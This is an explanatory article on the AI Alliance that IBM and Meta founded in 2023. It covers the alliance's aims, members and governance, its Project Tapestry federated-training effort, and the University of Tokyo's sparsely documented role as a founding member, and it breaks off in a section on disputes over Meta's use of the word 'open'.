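# The University of Tokyo and the IBM–Meta AI Alliance

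## What the AI Alliance was founded to do

On 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a coalition to promote open research and openly available technology in artificial intelligence. The founding list, published with the launch announcement, has 57 organizations, including IBM and Meta. They range from chipmakers to a hospital and include the University of Tokyo, whose executive vice president, Hiroaki Aihara, contributed a sentence of welcome.

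IBM and Meta built the alliance around the word "open", which people who work on AI use to mean several different things. Much of what the founders promised depends on which meaning they intended.

### Open and closed models

The model behind a chatbot is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model. A model trained on data broad enough that others can adapt it to many tasks is called a foundation model.

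GPT-4 and Llama 2, two foundation models from 2023, show the difference between closed and open models. GPT-4 was a closed model because OpenAI did not release its weights. Outsiders could type questions into OpenAI's service and get answers, but developers needed the company's permission to build on its models (Weiss, 2023, *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, Fortune). Llama 2 was an open-weight model because Meta let people download its weights. A university laboratory could run it on its own machines, train it further on Japanese text and look inside it, without sending any data to Meta.

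Llama 2 was not open source, a term from software for work whose licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose. Its licence required firms with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, a limit that ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* attributed to market competition. *Champion for Openness*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, therefore calls Llama 2 "semi-open" and places it partway along a scale. The scale runs from closed models such as GPT-4, through Llama 2, to models whose licences meet the standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, and then to releases that include the code for training the model from scratch. An outsider who has only the weights can use a model but cannot repeat the work that produced it.

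Open science is the broader practice of publishing methods, data, code and results so that others can check and build on them. A company can publish only part of its work, such as a training method without the model, or a model without details of its data.

The founders did not choose among these meanings. Sriram Raghavan, a vice president of AI research at IBM, said the alliance had no view yet on what "open" meant and would set up a working group to form one, perhaps with graded levels of openness for model releases (Lazzaro, 2023, *Meta and IBM's new AI Alliance wants to redefine the 'open' debate*). Critics were already disputing Meta's use of "open".

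### The six objectives

The founders announced that members would "start or enhance" projects in six areas. The word "enhance" allowed members to include existing work.

The alliance's most definite plans concerned evaluation and safety. Members would write benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and compile a catalogue of vetted tools for safety, security and trust. Axios' *Open source AI fights back* reports that a spokesperson gave the examples of existing open-source toolkits for explaining what a model does, protecting privacy, and testing for robustness and fairness. A developer about to release a chatbot could pick a bias test from the catalogue and run it. In an interview for Shein's *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation* (2023), Anthony Annunziata, IBM's director of AI open innovation, added benchmarks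 for releasing open models and for using them in applications. Much of this already existed, but the alliance could vet the tools and list them in one place. In SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Meta and others team up with academia and advocacy groups* (2023), the analyst Andy Thurai pointed out that developers could use MLPerf to measure performance, and Fairlearn or AI Fairness 360 to check fairness. MLCommons, the organisation behind MLPerf, was a founding member of the alliance.

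The founders wanted more open foundation models, specifically models that work in many languages, models that handle images or sound as well as text, and models for science. Members were to "advance the ecosystem" of such models, but did not promise to train one together. Darío Gil, then IBM's director of research, gave Weiss the example of a model that IBM had built with NASA from geospatial data and then released, and that could help track deforestation or predict crop yields. McKay's *IBM and Meta Form The AI Alliance* also lists shared open-source tools for training, tuning and running models as part of this goal.

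The hardware objective concerned accelerators, which are chips that specialise in the arithmetic of AI. Most developers in 2023 used Nvidia's, and a rival chip is of little use to a researcher without software that connects it to PyTorch, a toolkit in which researchers commonly build their models. The founders asked members to contribute to this software and to adopt it. McKay's account adds tests of AI workloads on different chips and ways to model their power use and carbon footprint. The AI Alliance's *Our Work* lists a later product that closely fits this description, a guide to the common accelerators and their software. The objective clearly served a commercial interest, since the founding members included AMD, Intel and Cerebras, which sell accelerators in competition with Nvidia, but not Nvidia itself.

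Universities had most to gain from the objective on skills and research, which called for teaching material and for research projects on models and tools that students and academics could join. The director of the US National Science Foundation, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that American researchers would get the alliance's tools through a pilot programme that supplies academics with AI resources. Gil told Weiss that IBM had committed about $100 million over five years to AI research at universities, but the founders announced no budget for the alliance itself.

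Another objective was to inform the public and policymakers about AI's "benefits, risks, solutions and precision regulation". "Precision regulation" is IBM's term for regulating risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. *Champion for Openness* says the alliance meant to educate and lobby. Both the European Union and the United States were considering policy on open AI when the alliance launched. EU negotiators were due to resume talks on the AI Act the next day and were still debating an exemption for some "free and open-source AI components", according to O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. President Biden had given the US commerce secretary until the following July to recommend a policy on powerful models with widely available weights.

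The remaining objective, to encourage open development through initiatives and events, was the vaguest. In practice it meant meetings where members would explore uses of AI and show what they had done with open technology.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The list consists of 25 companies, 18 universities and 14 other bodies. Besides the chipmakers, the companies include long-established firms such as Dell and Oracle and younger ones such as Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models, and Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion. The universities include Yale, Cornell and Berkeley in the United States, ETH Zurich and Imperial College London in Europe, and the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. The other 14 are public agencies such as NASA and the National Science Foundation, research centres such as the physics laboratory CERN, non-profits such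 as the Linux Foundation, and one hospital, the Cleveland Clinic.

Six of the listed members are Japanese, more than from any country except the United States. They include the University of Tokyo, Keio University, which is a private university in Tokyo, and the electronics and entertainment company Sony Group. Sakana AI is a Tokyo research company that three founders had set up that year, according to its *About* page. SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company SoftBank, had been launched four months earlier to develop Japanese language models (SoftBank 2023), which closely matched the alliance's interest in multilingual models. Fenrir, the least known of the six, develops apps and websites and has its head office in Osaka, according to its brochure *クラウド活用支援サービス*. No Japanese ministry or state research agency joined, although the United States and Singapore each had public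 agencies on the list. The University of Tokyo, as a national university, was the closest the alliance had to a Japanese public body.

People soon used "founding member" loosely. McKay counts the Israeli company AI21 Labs as a founder, though it is not on the published list. In *UB joins AI Alliance* (2024), the director of the University at Buffalo's AI institute calls the university a founding member, though it joined with 28 other organisations two months after the launch. The University of Tokyo was a founding member in the strict sense, since IBM and Meta named it in both the list and the headline above it.

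The press paid at least as much attention to the absence of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. The first four had already announced their own group, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, *Frontier Model Forum*, 2023). Their joint statement, which Google also published as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. The companies planned to fund and coordinate safety research on such models, agree on best practices and share information about risks with governments. Only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models could join. That ruled out nearly every university, so an institution like the University of Tokyo never really had a choice between the two groups.

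The alliance and the forum did not divide neatly into open and closed camps, though reporters generally presented them that way. *Champion for Openness* noted that the developers of some popular open models, including Mistral, were absent from the alliance. IT Business observed that Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the founders of Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that had joined the alliance. Meta itself later joined the forum, together with Amazon. The Frontier Model Forum dates the announcement to 20 May 2024.

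### How members were to work together

Raghavan told Lazzaro that a member of the alliance would start a project and run it independently, and other members would join if it suited them. In the announcement, the founders added member-led working groups for each main topic, to be followed by a governing board and a technical oversight committee that would set common standards for the projects. None of this existed when the alliance was announced; Gil told Weiss that the effort so far had gone into assembling the coalition and agreeing on its aims. He also said the eventual structure might include a separate non-profit body, which the alliance later set up.

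The organisers asked four things of prospective members in a set of questions and answers, the AI Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential*: agreement with the mission, a commitment to undertake significant projects, a contribution to the diversity of views, and a standing among people who build, teach or advocate AI. They set no minimum for any of the four, and described the programme as one of "flexible levels of collaboration and contribution". A project could be almost anything with a published result, and a later AI Alliance help page gives a data set, a software stack and a policy paper as examples. An organisation could therefore assign dozens of engineers to the alliance or do little more than lend its name, and it would be listed in the same way.

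Raghavan said the members had "double-digit billion dollars" of research and development capacity between them, and millions of students. The alliance could invite members to use these resources on its projects, but the launch plan gave it no power to direct them.

### The founders' reasons

Gil (2023) made the fullest case in *The future of AI is too important to be decided*, an essay published in Fortune on launch day. He began with OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, the month before, only for him to return within days. Gil thought the episode showed what happens when a technology that affects everyone depends on a few people working in relative secrecy. He wrote that AI was approaching "a fork in the road". Either a small number of companies would control it, with less innovation and doubtful oversight, or a broad set of institutions would develop it together,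 under safeguards of their own making. He named the University of Tokyo, Berkeley and ETH Zurich among the institutions he wanted in this joint effort. The OpenAI crisis cannot have been the origin of the alliance, since by Gil's own account the organisers had been recruiting for six months.

The organisers make a similar argument about safety. If many people can examine a technology, more of them can test it and find its faults, and its makers are easier to hold to account. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, cited both safety and competition as reasons for keeping their models closed.

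IBM also had an older quarrel with Microsoft in mind. It had backed the open-source operating system Linux in the 1990s, and Chris Padilla, its head of government affairs, told O'Brien that Microsoft was raising fears about open-source AI just as it had once opposed free rivals to Windows and Office. Thurai thought IBM might also benefit a lot if other members adopted its chips, cloud services and software, but doubted that the rest would gain much.

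Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave a shorter and more guarded justification. When companies develop AI openly, he said, more people can benefit from it, build products with it and work on making it safe. He added that the alliance would let members share tools and knowledge that help everyone make progress "whether models are shared openly or not". He told Axios much the same, saying that Meta's priority was more open collaboration in research, whether or not that led to more open models. On Clegg's account, a company could belong to the alliance in good faith and still keep its best model closed. The announcement did not oblige Meta or any other member to publish the weights of its next model.

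## Why the University of Tokyo joined and what it has done as a member

Little is publicly known about the University of Tokyo's part in the alliance. Its only known explanation for joining is one sentence in the launch announcement from its executive vice president, Hiroaki Aihara. Later accounts of the membership include the university, but its name does not appear among the known speakers at the alliance's Tokyo events or on the list of its Japan chapter.

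### Aihara's statement

The AI Alliance published nearly fifty statements from members with the announcement. In his, Aihara said that the university was "thrilled to be part of the AI Alliance" and would join the others in supporting open innovation and open science in AI, to benefit society at large. Most of this wording was the alliance's own. In the same announcement, the founders described themselves as organisations "coming together to support open innovation and open science in AI". Aihara added only the broad aim of benefiting society.

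He named no project, budget, department or researcher, and took no position on whether developers should release the weights of their most powerful models. His mention of open science is weak evidence that he or the university favoured releasing them, because he took the phrase from the alliance, and a scientist can want methods and data published and still think some weights too dangerous to release.

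Statements from other universities were often just as general. Jennifer Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley, said only that open innovation levels the playing field and lets everyone share in the benefits of generative AI. But some academics were specific in a sentence or two. Varsha Apte, the head of computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, hoped to help create speech and language models for a wider range of languages, accents and dialects. Adam Klivans of the University of Texas at Austin named the two groups that would lead its researchers' work, the Machine Learning Lab and Good Systems. Aihara may have been less specific because he spoke for a whole university, while Apte and Klivans each ran a department or laboratory. It is unclear from his statement which part of the university, if any, took charge of the membership.

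Of the other five Japanese founding members, only Keio University and Sony supplied statements, and both were more informative than Aihara's. Keio's president, Kohei Itoh, expected the alliance to play a key role in the university's efforts to combine research on supercomputing, quantum computing, semiconductors and AI. Like Aihara, he named no project, but he explained where AI fitted into Keio's research. Hiroaki Kitano, Sony's chief technology officer, wanted the members to work together on AI models, data, guidelines and best practices for safe and responsible use. He also mentioned the benefit of technology to "the creative community", a natural concern for a company that sells music, films and games.

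### How the university has explained other partnerships

The University of Tokyo said more when it joined a separate coalition, the AI-RAN Alliance, in April 2024. That alliance applies AI to radio access networks, the equipment that connects phones to a mobile network. Its members want to make networks more efficient, cut their power use and adapt existing infrastructure so that telecommunications companies can earn money from AI.

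In its announcement, *UTokyo joins the AI-RAN Alliance as a founding member* (2024), the university said it joined to promote research on a "next-generation cyber infrastructure", meaning an efficient and robust communications system that incorporates AI. It also hoped to put technology into practical use and extend its international work with industry. It argued that the coalition needed universities as well as companies, and noted that it was the first Japanese university to join. The announcement does not give a budget or name a department or lead researcher.

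The university did publish some of those details about a programme with Google. In *東京大学と Google が AI 分野の社会連携講座を設置* (2024), the University of Tokyo announced that it and Google had set up the AI Symbiotic Future Society Program in its Graduate School of Arts and Sciences on 1 November 2024. Associate professor Yohei Oseki is in charge of the programme, which is to last three years. It combines joint research involving Google's large language models, including Gemini, with student training that draws on Google's teaching material. The programme is part of the third phase of a partnership that began in 2020.

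The university evidently announces such details when it creates a unit with staff and a fixed term. The AI Alliance required no such unit, and members could decide how much to do. The vagueness of Aihara's statement may therefore be due as much to the alliance's looseness as to any lack of interest at the university.

The university also did not treat membership as a choice between rival groups. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia had stayed out of the AI Alliance, and the last three helped to launch the AI-RAN Alliance.

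### Earlier work with IBM

The university had already worked with IBM on quantum computing for four years when the AI Alliance began. A quantum computer calculates with qubits, which, unlike the bits of an ordinary computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Researchers hope these machines will eventually solve some problems that the best supercomputers cannot.

IBM and the university announced the Japan–IBM Quantum Partnership on 19 December 2019. The University of Tokyo (2019) described it as a national framework that other universities, companies and government could join. Aihara, then an executive director and vice president of the university, and Gil, IBM's director of research, both attended the press conference and later spoke for the AI Alliance. They appear together in a photograph of the event (University of Tokyo, 2019).

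On 30 July 2020 the partners launched the Quantum Innovation Initiative Consortium, which the university runs and whose members can do joint research on an IBM quantum computer. IBM (2020) listed Keio, industrial companies such as Toyota, Toshiba and Hitachi, and the financial groups Mizuho and MUFG among the participants. IBM installed the computer, a Quantum System One, in Kawasaki, next to Tokyo, and regular members had access from July 2021. According to the Government of Japan (2024), it was the country's first commercial gate-based quantum computer, a type that applies a sequence of operations to its qubits.

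Sources differ on the university's rights to the machine. Before the installation, the University of Tokyo wrote that it held exclusive rights to use the machine. RIKEN, a state research institute, lists the university as the owner and IBM as the operator. Either way, the university had a definite stake in the machine, far more than it is known to have had in any AI Alliance project.

On 21 May 2023, during the G7 summit in Hiroshima, the University of Tokyo signed a quantum research partnership with IBM and the University of Chicago, and another with Google and Chicago at the same ceremony. *Launch of Quantum Partnership Between UTokyo-UChicago-IBM, and UTokyo-UChicago-Google* (2023), the university's English notice of the event, mentions no sum of money for either agreement.

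SoftBank joined the consortium that September and planned to use an upcoming 127-qubit IBM machine for research, as the university announced in *SoftBank and UTokyo Launch Joint Research Collaboration* (2023). The Kawasaki computer had its 127-qubit processor by the autumn. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions became a founding member of the AI Alliance, which launched on 5 December. On 14 December, IBM (2023) announced plans to support quantum education for up to 40,000 students in Japan, South Korea and the United States. The plan included five universities, two of which were the University of Tokyo and Keio.

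The University of Tokyo's earlier work with IBM explains how the two came to know each other, but not what the university wanted from an alliance on open AI. IBM could plausibly have invited it to join the AI Alliance. The organisers had begun recruiting about six months before the launch, soon after the signing in Hiroshima. IBM knew the university's leaders well, and Keio, the only other Japanese university on the founding list, also belonged to the quantum consortium. But Aihara did not mention IBM or quantum computing in his statement, and Itoh, who did mention quantum computing, was speaking only for Keio.

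### The Tokyo events of 2024 and 2025

The alliance and the Linux Foundation held an AI Open Innovation Day in Tokyo on 15 May 2024. There the alliance announced that it had grown to 100 members, including three new ones from Japan: Panasonic, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, and Tokyo Institute of Technology. It also announced a working group on AI for materials and chemistry. *AI Open Innovation Day Tokyo*, the alliance's account of the day, lists seven members whose experts spoke, including Keio and Tokyo Institute of Technology but not the University of Tokyo.

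The event's online directory, Sched's *AI Open Innovation Day Japan 2024* (2024), lists 19 speakers, again with none from the University of Tokyo. Three other Japanese founding members provided speakers. Mariko Isogawa, who works on computer vision, came from Keio, Bojun Huang from Sony's research and development arm, and Kentaro Maegaito from the app developer Fenrir. Maegaito had begun leading the Japanese community around OpenSSA, an open-source AI project, that year, according to the biographies in the Linux Foundation's *AI Open Innovation Day* (2024). Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, like the University of Tokyo, had no speakers listed.

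One speaker, the language-processing specialist Naoaki Okazaki, had earned his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 2007 and held a research post there afterwards. But he spoke as a professor at Tokyo Institute of Technology, so his talk does not count as participation by the University of Tokyo.

A speaker list is limited evidence of who is involved in the alliance. There were only nineteen speakers for 100 members, and several came from organisations outside the alliance. The university's researchers may have been in the audience or helped with a project that nobody presented that day.

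The alliance held a full-day summit at Meta's Tokyo office on 26 June 2025. Its theme was AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In its invitation, the AI Alliance (2025) also promised discussion of industrial AI and sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can build, run and adapt without depending on a foreign supplier. Attendees could meet the alliance's working groups on subjects such as semiconductors and language models for Japan.

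The only speaker known by name is Kunihiro Tanaka, president of the Japanese cloud company SAKURA internet. The company's notice *AI Alliance 2025* (2025), published ten days before the event, lists him for a 15-minute talk on open infrastructure as the foundation of sovereign AI. He was to discuss how open hardware, cloud services and rules for handling data could give national AI strategies a neutral common base. Neither the notice nor the alliance's invitation names the other speakers, so it is unclear whether anyone from the University of Tokyo took part.

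### The Japan chapter

On the day of the summit, the AI Alliance (2025) launched AI Alliance Japan, a regional working group for open research and open-source AI. The group aimed to work on sovereign AI, including agents, data, models and evaluation suited to Japan's culture and economy. It also aimed to develop open-source AI for manufacturing, semiconductors, shipping and navigation, where companies need reliable systems that draw on detailed knowledge of the field. Alliance members in other countries could help with technical work and advocacy.

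The University of Tokyo was not among the chapter's nine initial members. Eight of them were companies: IBM, its subsidiary Red Hat, the industrial AI firm Aitomatic, the materials maker JSR, NEC, Panasonic, Mitsubishi Electric and SAKURA internet. The ninth was the National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute that joined the alliance at the same time.

None of the six Japanese organisations on the alliance's founding list (the University of Tokyo, Keio, Sony, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions and Fenrir) was an initial member of the Japanese chapter. Of the chapter's initial members, only IBM, Red Hat and Aitomatic had been in the alliance from the first day. The university's absence is therefore weak evidence about the university in particular. The chapter emphasised industry, so it may have appealed most to manufacturers and their suppliers, though Sony's absence does not fit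 that explanation very well.

The chapter's own page doesn't show much about who was active, either, and has very little on what members did after joining. It lists the nine organisations that signed up at the start, but has "TBD" instead of a name for each one's community leader, and describes the chapter's fortnightly video meetings as "coming soon".

Yusuke Miyao, a professor at the University of Tokyo, works on LLM-jp, which the alliance named as one of the first projects the chapter chose to support. The National Institute of Informatics leads the project, which aims to build open-source large language models for Japan. The institute also has a research centre for such models, the LLMC. LLMC (2025) listed Miyao among four people who would present the work of the centre and LLM-jp at a symposium on 25 November 2025. Another was Sadao Kurohashi, who heads both the institute and the centre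 and had spoken at the alliance's event in Tokyo the year before. Miyao's work is connected to the alliance through the institute, and the symposium programme does not link it to the university's own membership.

### What the title of founding member means

Readers can learn little about the university's involvement from its status as a founding member. IBM and Meta referred to "over 50 Founding Members and Collaborators" in the headline of the launch announcement and introduced the list as one of "partners and collaborators", but they never specified which organisations were founding members and which were collaborators. Several members, including AMD, the Cleveland Clinic and Imperial College London, called themselves founding members in their own statements, but Aihara did not claim the title for the university.

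Some organisations that joined later, such as the University at Buffalo, have also called themselves founding members. The University of Tokyo did much the same with the AI-RAN Alliance, which it joined two months after eleven other organisations had announced it. It has a better claim in the AI Alliance because it is on the founding list, but that does not mean it helped to plan the alliance or promised any money or staff.

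Later evidence of its membership is sparse. When the University of Utah joined, it named Yale, Notre Dame and the University of Tokyo as fellow members, which suggests that the University of Tokyo's name helped give the alliance academic standing. The AI Alliance's member page lists only four organisations. IBM and Meta are not among them, so the list is incomplete and can't be used to determine whether the University of Tokyo is still a member.

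The university's absence from these pages does not prove that it has withdrawn or been inactive. The alliance lets members join one another's projects, and a researcher in Tokyo could contribute code or comment on a draft without being named in a speaker list or on a chapter page.

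## How the alliance has been run and what it has produced

### From working groups to two non-profits

In February 2024 the alliance announced more than 20 new members and set up the first two of its promised working groups, on safety and policy. The alliance said the safety group would showcase tools, publish guidance, improve the software and data that developers use to detect sensitive information or security threats, and establish "a definitive set of benchmarking capabilities" for testing models. The policy group planned events where engineers could meet policymakers, and papers on subjects such as access to hardware and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also meant to speak to policymakers on behalf of everyone who relies on open-source AI, although two months earlier the alliance had no agreed view of what "open" meant.

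Membership grew quickly at first, then slowed. The founding list had 57 organisations, and the alliance counted 100 by May 2024, more than 180 by June 2025 and more than 200 by April 2026. By the summer of 2026, Annunziata put the total at 205 organisations in 29 countries, according to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*.

Annunziata also spoke of more than 100 projects. Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*, an invitation to an alliance briefing, gives the same number of members but "more than 30 open projects". Both counts may be correct, since almost anything with a published result can count as a project.

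On 20 June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits: a charity for research and education under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and a trade association under section 501(c)(6). The charity would support scientific and open-source projects, while the trade association would work on policy, technology and industry standards. The alliance now calls them the AI Alliance Community and the AI Alliance Association. Donors can usually deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income, but not gifts to a trade association, which American law leaves much freer to lobby.

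In 2025 the alliance described the charity as "a registered 501(c)(3) organization", but according to a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page in November 2026, the US tax authority had not yet ruled on the charity's application.

### Fees, votes and lobbying

The charity charges no membership fee, but the AI Alliance expects member organisations to contribute resources, without setting an amount. A university could presumably offer researchers' time, data or computing power.

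The trade association has four paid membership tiers, but the AI Alliance does not list their prices. The silver tier is for companies with more than 100 people, and another is for start-ups, small businesses and non-profits aligned with industry. Members in both can join working groups, attend events, and publish and publicise their work through the association. Gold members can also lead working groups, get support for a project and vote for the policy committee. Platinum members get a seat on the committee. Members of the association automatically become members of the charity.

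Part of the dues goes to lobbying. For 2026 and 2027 the association plans a publicity campaign, a series of explanatory papers, and briefings for Congress, the administration and federal agencies. It also wants to write an AI counterpart to the "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce", a 1997 Clinton administration policy that favoured letting private companies lead the growth of internet trade. The association considers regulation a major threat to open models and says "the other side", which it does not name, is well organised and well funded.

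A university can therefore belong to the alliance for free, but it has no obvious way onto the policy committee. None of the association's tiers mentions universities, and only gold and platinum members get a vote or a seat. On its membership page, the association advertises the alliance's "200+ member organizations" beside names such as IBM, Meta and Sony Group, and that count could include universities with no say in the association's policies.

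The two bodies share a 2026 target of raising more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, plus 10,000 GPU-years of donated computing (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year). They also want 500 organisations to contribute to open-source AI. The founders announced no budget in 2023, and it is unclear how much money the alliance has raised.

### Who sits on the boards

In June 2025 IBM and Meta were to co-chair both boards. Annunziata took IBM's seat on each, and the alliance reserved the other for an unnamed Meta representative. The charity's board also had a seat for an unnamed representative of ETH Zurich, the only university on either board. The charity's other board members were Jose Plehn of the data company BrightQuery, Greg Lindahl of the web-archiving non-profit Common Crawl, and Rebecca Weiss of MLCommons. Christopher Nguyen, who runs Aitomatic, and Sean Hughes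 of the software company ServiceNow joined the association's board.

Ten months later the alliance had still not filled the places for Meta and ETH Zurich. Its *Leadership* page in April 2026 had "To be announced" beside both names. By June the alliance had removed the two entries, and Hughes was no longer listed on the association's board. In August the page listed Annunziata as chairman and Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Meta and co-founded the company AMI Labs. Nobody on the page represented Meta or ETH Zurich.

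The AI Alliance's *Leadership* page changed again in the autumn. By late November, it no longer named Annunziata and listed nobody under the association's board. The alliance, Meta and ETH Zurich have given no known public explanation for any of these changes. The association still named Meta as a member in 2026, despite Meta's absence from the boards. IBM also kept a link through Agata Ferretti, who leads the alliance's work in Europe and works at IBM Research in Zurich.

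The founders promised a technical oversight committee. The closest equivalent is a steering committee that guides project strategy and reviews progress. It has representatives from 20 members, including companies, governments, universities and non-profits. Nguyen and Hughes both had seats, according to their biographies on the alliance's site. The other 18 members are not publicly known, so it is unclear which universities are represented.

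### What members have built

SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry, is one of the alliance's clearest products. Aitomatic led its development with other alliance members, and the alliance calls it the first open-source language model for semiconductors. A model built for the field can supply specialised knowledge that chip engineers need and a general chatbot may lack. SemiKong also contributes to the founders' goal of more open foundation models. The alliance has since extended the approach to shipping, and its Japan chapter has adopted both semiconductors and shipping as subjects.

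The Open Trusted Data Initiative goes beyond the launch plan, since none of the six objectives mentioned data sets. Hughes helped start it, and its purpose is to give companies a clear way to comply with the EU's AI Act and related rules.

The alliance has also produced work on evaluation, the most definite part of the founders' plan. In October 2025 it presented GEO-Bench-2, a benchmark for geospatial AI. In April 2026 it introduced CUBE, which should let developers package a benchmark for AI agents once and reuse it. Agent benchmarks often need their own software and simulated environments, so a common way to package them could save laboratories a lot of repeated work.

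In September 2025, the alliance announced a partnership with the National AI Research Resource pilot, which was to bring the alliance's tools to American researchers. This may be the alliance's most relevant result for universities, but it would be of little direct use in Tokyo.

These products partly meet several objectives, but most are fairly specialised. Until 2026 the alliance had no joint project to build a large general model.

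### How Project Tapestry works

The AI Alliance (2026) launched Project Tapestry on 8 April 2026 and announced LeCun's appointment the same day. The alliance wants institutions in many countries to jointly train a model that outperforms every other. LeCun argues that people who download an open-weight model have no part in making it, because a few companies still choose the training data and the design.

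About 30 researchers and officials worked out a first design in Paris on 7 and 8 May, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. Training begins with a shared base model. The organisers plan to use an existing open-weight model at first and to train their own once they have enough data and computing power. Each partner receives a copy and trains it further on its own machines, using data that never leaves them. The partner sends back only the resulting changes to the copy's weights, called weight updates.

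The organisers then merge the updates into the shared model. Suppose one of its weights is 0.50, and training raises it to 0.56 in India and lowers it to 0.48 in Australia. The simplest method is to average the two updates, +0.06 and −0.02, which gives +0.02 and a new shared weight of 0.52. A computer repeats this for every weight, and the partners receive the improved model and train it again.

Dean Wampler, who leads the alliance's technical work, believes averaging alone is not enough. He wants reviewers to examine each update before accepting it, much as the maintainers of open-source software examine new code, and to record every contribution so that they can later remove a bad one.

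Partners can also adapt the shared model to their own language, laws or industry and keep the result. A ministry could train its version on confidential records without the other partners seeing it. Nguyen, the project's chief architect, wants the design to prevent partners from having things taken away "because somebody changed their business model". A partner that holds a copy of the weights can keep using it whatever the others do, but would not get later improvements if it left.

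Partners can publish some of their data, or allow the consortium to train models on it but not redistribute it.

Keeping data local does not guarantee its privacy, because a model can memorise parts of its training text, and someone with the weights may then be able to extract them. Wampler has named this as one of the hard problems, along with hardware differences and the choice of merging method. One of the provisional work groups listed on the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical website is to study what updates reveal and consider differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can influence a model.

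The charity hosts Tapestry, and the AI Alliance plans a separate board for it with representatives of the main contributors. The AI Alliance said in July that the trade association helps raise the money. Organisations apply to Tapestry with a letter of intent and do not have to buy one of the association's membership tiers. A university could therefore take part without paying dues, as Monash in Australia and Stony Brook in the United States already do.

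### First results

The AI Alliance announced on 30 September 2026 that Project Tapestry had completed its first technical milestone on 1 September (*Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI*, 2026). BharatGen, a publicly funded Indian programme, and Monash University trained models together with sites in Sydney and Virginia. They exchanged weights but moved no training data, according to the alliance's *Project Tapestry* page.

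The experiment showed that the method can run across institutions and continue through interruptions. When one site dropped off the network, the others kept training with the latest update they had. It also showed that halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. But frequent merging requires sending large files between continents, so partners with slow connections may struggle to keep up.

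Unequal hardware also caused difficulty. The Indian site had more chips and network capacity than the Australian one and finished processing its data first, so it merged only a couple of updates from its partner. It therefore gained little from the Australian site's work, which is awkward for a project that depends on partners with very different resources.

The most disappointing result was that training a model further on culturally grounded material changed its answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. In June the AI Alliance had reported progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. That claim warrants some caution if the evidence came from surveys.

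None of this tests whether Tapestry can match the best models. The next stage, planned for September to November 2026, involved training across more sites, closing the gap between survey answers and behaviour, and turning draft rules on data into a framework that partners could sign. In late November the alliance still listed its training platform as work in progress. It planned to train a small base model from scratch by the end of the year and to attempt one as large as the leading laboratories' models no earlier than summer 2027, if it had the computing power, data and money.

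No Japanese organisation is on the list of consortium members. Besides BharatGen and the two universities, the listed members are Aitomatic and Flower Labs, with OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile industry body GSMA joining for the next stage. But Japanese officials took part in the Paris workshop. Michitaka Tsuda spoke about Open Data Spaces, a system that lets organisations share data without giving up control of it. Common Crawl (2026) describes the system as Japanese government work. The alliance links Tsuda to both the economy ministry and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body that also sent Hideki Hanami. Nobody from the University of Tokyo is on the workshop's published list of attendees.

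## What critics say about the alliance and about open models

Critics of the AI Alliance object that it promoted "open" AI without saying what the word meant, and that it serves the commercial interests of its sponsors, Meta above all. Other critics, who rarely mention the alliance, object to releasing the weights of powerful models because nobody can take the weights back. No known critic has faulted the University of Tokyo itself.

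### The dispute over the word "open"

At the launch, Raghavan proposed levels of openness instead of a definition. Lazzaro thought this might suit Meta, which was calling Llama 2 open source although the model did not meet the usual criteria. A new scale would let Meta change the criteria instead of the model.

The Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual criteria for open source, had already asked Meta to correct its claim that Llama 2 was open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argues that the Llama 2 licence breaks two points of its definition for software, which forbid discrimination against persons or groups (point 5) and against fields of endeavour (point 6).

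Paragraph 2 of the licence limited commercial use. The wording for the next version, Llama 3, appears on slides in Joomla Community Magazine's *2025 Affiliates Town Hall* (2025). A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model had to ask for a licence, which Meta could refuse at its "sole discretion". The clause therefore affected companies that were already very large, but not start-ups that passed the limit later. The Open Source Initiative said that a licence with such a limit is not open source, though it did not question Meta's wish to hold back competitors.

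The licence also came with an Acceptable Use Policy that banned certain uses, including some related to critical infrastructure and controlled substances. The Open Source Initiative argued that work in these areas might do a lot of good, and that nobody can predict where a technology will prove useful. The Linux kernel, for example, ended up in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. The Initiative also objected to a rule that users must obey the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. The case against these restrictions is less clear-cut than the case against the commercial limit, because a developer who worries about misuse has an obvious reason to forbid some uses.

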